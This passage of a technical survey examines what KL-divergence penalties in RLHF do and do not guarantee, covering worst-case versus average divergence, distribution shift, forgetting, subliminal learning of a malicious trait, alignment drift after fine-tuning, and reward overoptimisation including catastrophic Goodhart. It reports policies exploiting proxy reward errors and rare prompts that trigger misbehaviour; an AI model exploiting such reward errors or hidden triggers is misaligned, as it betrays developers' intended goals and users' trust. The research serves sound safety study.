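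Theory can also bound the divergence before training has reached the optimum. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) analyses an idealised algorithm and proves that after t − 1 updates the divergence is at most r_max·(t − 1)/λ at every state, where r_max is the largest reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The proof assumes that the algorithm performs each update exactly at every state, which a network trained on samples doesn't do. The bound also grows with every update. With r_max = 1 and λ = 0.05, it reaches 2,000 nats after 100 updates.

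Even a prompt from the training distribution may be missing from the training set. If a type of prompt makes up one in 10,000 of the distribution, a random set of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds how far the objective measured on a finite set of prompts and answers can be from its true value. The bound holds with high probability and applies to the average. The paper also analyses clipping extreme log ratios to reduce noise. Clipping biases the objective by at most β times the average amount cut off, so it can hide a very large ratio while barely changing the average, if that ratio is rare.

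### No function of the average bounds the maximum

Suppose a policy differs from the reference policy in only one state, which makes up one in 10,000 of the states in training. The divergence there is 20 nats, enough for the policy to always take an action that the reference policy takes once in 485 million times. The average divergence is 0.0001 × 20 = 0.002 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty lowers the average reward by 0.0001 points, which a developer would never notice in the noise of a training run.

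If the state becomes more common in use, the average grows in proportion, though the policy itself hasn't changed:

| Share of the state | Average divergence, nats | Worst-case divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (training) | 0.002 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 20 |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. Their Proposition 3.10 states that no function f can guarantee

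D_max ≤ f(D_avg)

for all pairs of policies. They write it for the total divergence over an answer, measured from the policy that generated the data to the policy in training. Neither choice matters to the proof.

Their proof uses one context with probability p and a divergence of 1 nat, and no divergence elsewhere. As p shrinks, the average goes to zero while the maximum stays at 1. This shows only that f can't approach zero along with the average, since the constant function f = 1 still bounds the maximum in this example. Making the divergence grow as the context becomes rarer rules out every function. For any average k above zero and any number M larger than k, a context with probability k/M and divergence M, with no divergence elsewhere, gives an average of (k/M)·M = k and a maximum of M. If f existed, f(k) would have to be at least M for every such M, which is impossible for a finite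 number.

The proof requires states of arbitrarily low probability. If every state in S had probability at least ρ_min, the worst-case divergence could be at most D_avg/ρ_min. In a simulated game with 100 equally common states, an average divergence of 0.002 nats would limit the divergence to 0.2 nats in every state. For text, ρ_min is so small that the bound is too large to be useful.

Taking the maximum over a sample doesn't solve the problem. The estimator in *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, can use only states in the current batch. A batch of 512 independently drawn states would miss the rare state in the example 95% of the time. A developer would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would have to compute the full divergence at each one. Li and colleagues filter training sequences by their largest divergence, but their main guarantee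 applies only if the limit holds in every reachable context.

Reinforcement learning does produce concentrated changes in practice. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' answers to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for the version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the version trained with SimpleRL, which constrains the policy more tightly. If 98% of positions contribute nothing, the average over the remaining 2% is fifty times the overall average, so the overall average can hide large differences between positions. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that can't exceed 0.69 nats, so its results can't be used to detect a state with a KL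 divergence of 20. The positions also come from ordinary competition problems, so the results provide no evidence about rare prompts.

### Carrying the average over to new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the states met in training and those met in use. Let ρ be the state distribution in training and ρ′ the one in use. If the policies stay fixed, the new average is

Σₛ ρ′(s)·KL(s) = Σₛ ρ(s)·[ρ′(s)/ρ(s)]·KL(s) ≤ C·Σₛ ρ(s)·KL(s), where C = maxₛ ρ′(s)/ρ(s)

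and KL(s) is short for KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)). The inequality replaces each ratio with the largest one, which is valid because KL(s) is never negative. So the average divergence in use is at most C times the average in training. In the example, the rare state goes from 0.0001 to 0.1, so C = 1,000 and the limit is 2 nats, exactly the value in the table.

The bound is useful for mild shifts. Suppose programming prompts make up half of the training prompts and 90% of the prompts in use, with the mix within the programming and non-programming groups unchanged. Then C is 1.8, and an average divergence of 0.002 nats can rise to at most 0.0036.

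If some state occurs in use and never in training, C is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound is nearly as useless for long texts, where the ratio is a product over tokens. If each of the 200 tokens in a prompt is only 5% more likely among the new users, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is about 17,000 times more likely. Nobody can reliably estimate C or the worst-case divergence from samples, because both are maximums over states.

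A modest overall difference between the two state distributions doesn't guarantee a small C either. In the example, KL(ρ′‖ρ) is only about 0.6 nats because 90% of the states in use come from the part of the distribution that hardly changed.

The bound does not account for generalisation, the tendency of a model to behave similarly in similar states. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, account for it when they study errors in a learned reward. For each pair of reward functions that the learner could choose between, they divide the squared difference at one state and action by the average squared difference on the data. Their coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the functions are simple, say linear in a few features, two that agree on the data must nearly agree elsewhere,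 so the coefficient can be finite even at a point missing from the data.

One could define a similar coefficient for the gap between two policies, but it would be of little use for a large neural network. Such a network can represent two policies that match on all the training data and differ completely when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, which makes the average squared difference on the data zero and the coefficient infinite. Zhao and colleagues also give a weaker requirement, which averages the coefficient over the optimal policy's actions. But this average still uses the training distribution of contexts, so it doesn't cover new prompts.

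### New prompts, new responses and avoided states

The state distribution shifts when the prompts, the environment's responses or the choice of actions change.

New prompts are the most familiar source of shift. A model trained on homework questions may be deployed in a hospital, or a news story may make a rare question common overnight. The average divergence can then rise even if neither policy changes. The most extreme shift comes from a user who searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. If that user finds the rare state in the example, they can reach it in every conversation, and the average divergence over those conversations is then 20 nats. Only a bound on the worst-case divergence protects against such a user.

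An environment can respond differently even when the prompts stay the same. The probabilities of tool outputs cancel in the log ratio, but they still determine how often each state enters the average. Suppose a command fails 1% of the time in the training sandbox and 10% of the time on a customer's computers, independently of earlier failures. The probability of three failures in a row is then one in a million in the sandbox and one in a thousand on the customer's computers, so the state that follows them is a thousand times more likely there. If the customer's system returns a message that the sandbox could never produce, the ratio between the resulting state's probabilities on the two systems is infinite.

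The average also gives little weight to states that the policy seldom chose to enter during training. In the earlier two-token example, the policies differed by 4 nats after "Yes", but that difference added almost nothing to the penalty for a policy that seldom opened with "Yes". Some programming interfaces let a developer write the beginning of the model's answer, and a developer who writes "Yes" puts the policy directly in the state where the divergence is the full 4 nats. The policy can also reach rarely visited states when a higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, or when a person takes over an agent's task for a few steps and then hands it back.

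There is some direct evidence that a policy drifts where the penalty doesn't apply. A language model can assign a probability to a user's question as well as to an answer, but it generates only the answers in training, so the usual penalty leaves out its predictions inside the question. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) measured divergence on both questions and answers during reinforcement learning with a fixed budget for the divergence of the model's actions. The divergence on answers stayed nearly flat, while the divergence between the new and old models' distributions over questions kept rising. The training questions came from a fixed source, so the rise reflects a change in the model. This drift may be harmless in itself, since chat models don't normally write the user's questions, but a developer who measured only the divergence on answers would have missed it.

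The effects of the three sources of shift multiply. Suppose that reaching the rare state in the running example takes an unusual prompt, then an unlikely action, then a tool failure. If each of these becomes ten times as likely in use, given the ones before it, the state's frequency rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and the average divergence rises from 0.002 to 2 nats.

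## Whether divergence measured in training predicts behaviour on other inputs

A small average divergence does not mathematically limit what a policy does on prompts not covered in training. But neural networks generalise, so the divergence on one set of prompts might still predict behaviour on another. Several research groups have measured or penalised KL divergence on one set of inputs and then tested the model on a different set.

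### Divergence on a new task and forgetting of old ones

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some versions with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written answers, and others with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They then tested dozens of versions on six general benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old skills much better.

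The best predictor of forgetting was

E_{x∼new task} [ KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)) ]

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. All the prompts x come from the new task, so the measurement needs no data from the old ones. For the language models, a quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

A toy experiment gave a much tighter fit. The researchers trained a small three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions could score perfectly. They measured forgetting on the clothing images, with roughly 500 runs for each training method, and compared several predictors:

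| Change caused by fine-tuning | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on digits | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on digits | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations (better of two measures) | 0.55 |

The network had an extra input that marked each image as a digit or as clothing, so in principle it could have changed its behaviour only on digits. Training on digits still damaged its performance on clothing. Because the two tasks share parameters, the divergence on one gives information about the other.

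Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reducing the divergence reduces forgetting. For each digit image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the network's original output, then used supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from that distribution. These networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the divergence matters more than the choice of algorithm, at least in the toy problem.

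The direction of the divergence limits what we can conclude about safety from these results. KL(π₀‖π) is large when the new model has stopped doing things the old one did, which is close to what forgetting means, but as the bleach example showed, it responds only weakly to new behaviour. It can therefore predict lost skills well, which is what the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* measure, and still be poor at detecting newly acquired misbehaviour. KL(π‖π₀), the direction used in the KL penalty, did almost as well in the toy problem, but that test also measured accuracy on an old task.

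Reinforcement learning stayed close to the original model without any penalty because it learns from the policy's own samples. Each update makes the successful answers among those samples more likely. For rewards of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The proof requires the available policies to form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't. An experiment on the chemistry questions still supports the explanation. Two algorithms that learned from the model's own samples moved less from the original model than two that learned from fixed answers, whether or not they also lowered the probability of wrong answers.

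### The same divergence with different amounts of forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a looser relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following formatting instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested each model on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from either a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or the model itself before fine-tuning.

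For the two smallest models, they estimated KL(π₀‖π) on 100 examples from the evaluation set. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, its correlation with the average drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation. Some of the combinations show how far apart the two quantities can be:

| Model and training task | Method | KL(π₀‖π) | Average drop on other tasks, points |
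|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | supervised, original model's answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | supervised, original model's answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | supervised, original model's answers | 52.4 | 6.9 |
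| Llama 1B, Countdown | reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

For each model and task, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But a divergence of 3 on one task came with far more forgetting than a divergence of 70 on another. Divergences on Countdown were consistently much larger, up to 1,255, perhaps because its solutions are longer and divergence is summed over every token in an answer. A developer could reasonably use divergence to compare training runs on the same task, but these results don't support a fixed threshold below which a model is safe from forgetting.

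A KL penalty did not explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, and the balance between gains on the target task and losses elsewhere was similar, except for Llama models trained on instructions. The source of the training data mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but a lot when all the answers came from the original model.

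The researchers illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(π*‖π), where π* is the target distribution, while reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*). When the starting policy already had a separate peak for each, reinforcement learning moved the new peak into place and left the old one almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the researchers placed the new target further away. Training on a model's own samples preserves its old behaviour less well if the new task requires something very different from what the model already does.

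Supervised fine-tuning could cause drastic losses. On a test of ordinary conversation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before fine-tuning, none after supervised training on Countdown, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task. All these tests used inputs from outside the training task, but most were ordinary benchmark questions. The safety sets include WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests, but nobody searched for prompts that would defeat these models. The forgetting score also averages safety with mathematics and other skills, so it could stay small even if a model stopped refusing one rare kind of request.

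### Blocking a hidden trait

Training can add unwanted traits as well as remove skills. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model a system prompt that made it malicious and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any visible traces of the prompt, then used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the model on up to 10,000 of these sequences. The copy saw no malicious text, but it gave misaligned answers to 29.55% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model.

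A KL divergence explains how the numbers can carry the trait. For a sequence r, let

G(r) = log P(r | malicious prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

where the average runs over several neutral system prompts. When the malicious model generates r, the expected value of G is the average KL divergence from its distribution over sequences to the neutral ones. If the malicious prompt changes the distribution of numbers at all, the training data therefore contain a positive signal on average. On average, five tokens in each malicious sequence carried about 71% of the signal, measured by absolute size. A modest change on harmless inputs can thus go with a large change in answers to unrelated questions.

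The researchers then added KL penalties of different weights to the supervised training:

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55% | 99.87% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% |
| KL penalty, weight 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.38% |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% |
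| Penalty on the malicious direction only | 6.45% | 99.88% |

The KL penalty worked, but at a weight of 5 it lowered accuracy by more than 12 points. It discourages every change from the reference policy, so it restrains learning of both the number task and the trait.

The method in the last row, which Liu and colleagues call corridor regularisation, is more selective. Before training, they compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers under malicious and neutral system prompts. The difference defines a direction. During training, they measure how far the model has moved along it and apply a penalty only when the movement leaves a narrow band around the starting point. This removed most of the trait with almost no downside, but a developer has to know which trait to look for. In their experiments with several models, movement along the direction didn't always match behaviour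 either. A Llama model moved measurably in the malicious direction while its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1%.

The test questions are very different from the number sequences used in training, but there were only eight of them. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from every trained model and repeated the training with three random seeds. If a model gave no misaligned answers in 160 independent samples, its true rate on those eight questions could still be as high as 1.9% at 95% confidence. More samples would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show whether a different question reliably triggers the trait.

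A related problem is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. One defence, BLOCK-EM, restrains selected internal features instead of the divergence between outputs. Liu and colleagues report that it suppressed misalignment in short training runs, but that the misalignment later returned, apparently through other pathways in the network. Testing soon after training begins can therefore make a constraint look more effective than it is. The same could happen with a KL penalty, which also limits only the divergence that appears on the training inputs.

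### Drift in alignment after ordinary fine-tuning

Most developers fine-tune on useful data, not on the outputs of a malicious model. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias, sycophancy and acceptance of shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning changed these scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Their reinforcement learning used a KL penalty toward the reference policy, so this comparison alone can't separate the penalty's effect from the effect of learning from the model's own samples.

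They tested the penalty more directly by adding β·KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over prompts, to supervised fine-tuning. For two of the models, they classified 112 measurements as shifted, statistically equivalent to the reference within 5 points, or inconclusive.

| β | Average change, points | Shifted | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
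| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The penalty used the same direction of KL as RLHF, and the tests had little to do with mathematics or programming, so this is fairly direct evidence that a KL penalty limits drift on other inputs. However, only a strong penalty had much effect. At β = 0.05, the number of shifted measurements was no lower than with no penalty, and even at β = 0.5, fewer than half the measurements were demonstrably equivalent to the reference. The penalty preserves the reference policy's behaviour whether it is good or bad, so it also reduced the improvements that came from fine-tuning.

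The averages also hide large individual changes. In the comparison without a penalty, supervised fine-tuning changed the detailed scores by 8.76 points on average, but single scores fell by as much as 67.6 points or rose by as much as 42.6. Reinforcement learning left most scores unchanged, but it made Llama3.1-8B much more likely to invent answers to questions about things that don't exist or that it misremembered. It also made the model better at refusing disguised harmful requests.

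One of the 15 tests was adversarial in a limited sense. It wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak templates, which are standard texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The set of templates was fixed, so the test doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by searching for new attacks.

Elcock and colleagues also found that during supervised fine-tuning, some scores worsened early and then partly recovered, while the models' internal representations kept moving away from the reference. A score that returns to its old value is therefore weak evidence that the model has returned to its old state, and the difference might still appear on inputs outside the test.

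### Choosing the prompts for the penalty

A developer can apply the penalty to prompts from outside the task being taught. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how an edit to a prompt would change its own answer. The training data came from the original model, so it would become inaccurate if fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty on 1% of the training samples, using general conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The supervised loss applied only to the final "Yes" or "No", so the penalty put little pressure on the skill being taught.

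On held-out transcripts, the model trained with a light KL penalty had a divergence from the original model of only 0.03 before the final question, about as much as the change from storing the model's weights at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision. It also kept its ability to reason at length before answering, which the same training damaged without the penalty. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions about itself. This preliminary experiment on one model shows that a light penalty can preserve ordinary behaviour, but the transcripts resembled normal use, so it didn't test whether the model stays close to the original on prompts designed to make the two behave differently.

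Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, let the developer name the behaviour to protect and then choose training examples that disturb it as little as possible. They define off-target drift as

D_R = E_{x∼R} [ KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)) ]

where R is a distribution of reference prompts, for example prompts that might draw out toxic replies. For a small change Δθ in the model's parameters, the drift is approximately ½·Δθᵀ·F·Δθ. The matrix F, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the model's outputs on the reference prompts respond to each direction of change. The method finds the update that helps the new task most within a drift budget, then picks the set of training examples whose combined effect comes closest to that update. In tests on code generation, medical questions, emotional-support conversations and instruction following, it reduced drift on the chosen behaviours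 and remained competitive on the new tasks. The trade-off is harder when the directions that help the new task are the same ones that disturb the reference behaviour.

By Pinsker's inequality, a drift of D_R can raise the probability of any specified set of bad answers by at most √(D_R/2), averaged over the reference prompts. This bound covers bad answers that nobody tested for, provided that the reference prompts represent the prompts the model receives in use and the developer has measured the drift accurately.

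A bound on the average divergence guarantees much less about any single prompt, because a rare prompt adds little to the average. If the divergence is KL(reference ‖ policy), the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt can rise from practically zero to 99% while the divergence on that prompt is as low as ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats.

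## Whether the penalty contains errors in the reward

A reward model should be most accurate on answers like those it was trained on, which usually come from the reference policy or a model close to it. A KL penalty is supposed to keep the new policy near such answers, where the proxy reward used in training still tracks the true reward that the designers care about. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the penalty's main purpose in RLHF.

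A KL penalty does not guarantee that errors in the reward stay contained. The reward can be accurate on average under the reference policy and still be very wrong on answers that policy almost never gives, and a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can give some of those answers far more often. The harm depends on how large those errors are and on whether the overrated answers are also bad.

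### Reward overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

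The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is reward overoptimisation. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), two formulas fit the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data, among other things. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n sampling and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

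Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only when the developer picks a strength that stops the policy near the gold score's peak.

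The gold score doesn't peak at the same KL divergence for every method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. A large change to the policy that is unrelated to the reward can also use up a KL budget without changing the proxy or gold score.

Later work found the same pattern with other alignment methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence and about the same as that of a quadratic in d. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods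 and model sizes.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between answers. A policy with an average divergence of at most K nats can then gain at most

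σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit in K holds because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). A policy can therefore gain at most two standard deviations with 2 nats of KL divergence, and at most four with 8 nats.

The limit in M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about σ·√(2·log N) above the mean, so even a policy that made perfect use of the data could gain no more than this, with N = 2pM. Once K passes roughly log(pM), extra divergence allows more overoptimisation but no further gain that the data can support. Multiplying the amount of data by a thousand raises this threshold by only 6.9 nats.

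Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about equally well. They sampled every answer from the reference policy, 8,192 per prompt, and then selected or reweighted the answers by proxy score. They did not train a policy, so they couldn't observe errors on answers the reference policy would almost never give.

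An alternative is to make the reward more conservative by training against an adversarially perturbed version of it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports that this method reached a peak gold score of 1.43 in a benchmark, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit of σ·√(2K) assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Kwa and colleagues consider what happens without that assumption. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

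They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average proxy reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, and keep the relative probabilities the same among those answers and among the rest. The high-scoring answers now contribute at least t·(c/t) = c to the average. If the reference policy gave them a total probability of q(t), then

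KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (c/t)·log[1/q(t)]

For a heavy tail, log[1/q(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, it grows in proportion to t and the divergence stays near c. The table works this out for c = 10, so in every row the answers above the threshold contribute at least 10 points to the average:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if q(t) = t⁻³ | KL if q(t) = e⁻ᵗ | KL for a standard normal |
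|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the power law, one answer in 100,000 can produce the whole gain while adding almost no divergence. If the true reward V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence also keeps the average of V close to its average under the reference policy, so nearly all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The construction also works for language models, because a policy that writes one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over complete answers.

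The bound of R/β on the optimal policy's divergence does not apply here, because it requires rewards with a finite range R. With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalising constant Z(x) is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. But the theorem proves only that harmful policies with low divergence exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too.

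If the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward provably grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. Some of the optimisation goes into raising X instead of V, but it never lowers the average true reward.

Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the tails. Suppose the true reward V has a standard normal distribution, and the error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The error then averages zero at every level of true reward. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from answers with V between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't bring the average true reward above 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0. It should be 1, because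 even within that range, a higher V makes an extreme score more likely.

### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, and 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat with a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both sets of scores looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

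Samples can't reveal much about answers rarer than about one in 16,000, so the researchers also ran a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best had a reward of 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama was −1339.70. Suppose a policy copies Llama 99% of the time and outputs this sequence the other 1%. Its divergence from Llama is

0.01·(ln 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

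The paper gives Llama's average reward as 0.3329, so the gain is 0.01·(2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019. It reports 0.02571, which would be right if Llama's average were −0.3329. The gain is tiny in both cases. A policy with the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats could give only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's answers, which would raise the reward far more.

This is decent evidence that these two models don't allow catastrophic Goodhart, but it isn't conclusive, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

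In a further experiment, Kwa and colleagues deliberately created a heavy-tailed proxy reward. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained Pythia 1B on this proxy with PPO, adjusting the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure can occur with a KL penalty, but not how common it is.

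If real reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed errors don't explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Independent, normally distributed noise doesn't explain them either. If the noise had the same variance as the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward on average, and the gold score would keep rising. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, and that some features the proxy overrates also make answers worse. But OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or a better search might find heavy tails in both.

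Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and a program that awards 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise produces a bounded reward automatically. But a bounded reward can still be inaccurate, as the bleach example showed. Clipping can also introduce an error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

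### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

A policy can also leave the region where the proxy is accurate through many small changes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses how much insulin to give as the patient's glucose level changes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so the two look similar at any given glucose level. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

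A simple example of the problem has two states, one good and one bad, where the bad state is permanent. At each step in the good state, an agent has a 1% chance of leaving under the reference policy and a 2% chance under the new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in the good state is only 0.004 nats. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time spent in the good state falls from about one half to one third.

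Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Changing the penalty's formula doesn't help, because a stricter penalty can be offset by a longer episode and a smaller chance of leaving the good state in both policies. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, the divergence in the good state is ten times smaller, but the loss of time there is the same.

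The proof depends on averaging the divergence over steps, which makes the change look negligible. In both versions of the example, the discounted sum of the divergences is about 0.13 nats, so the change would show up in a KL budget for the whole episode.

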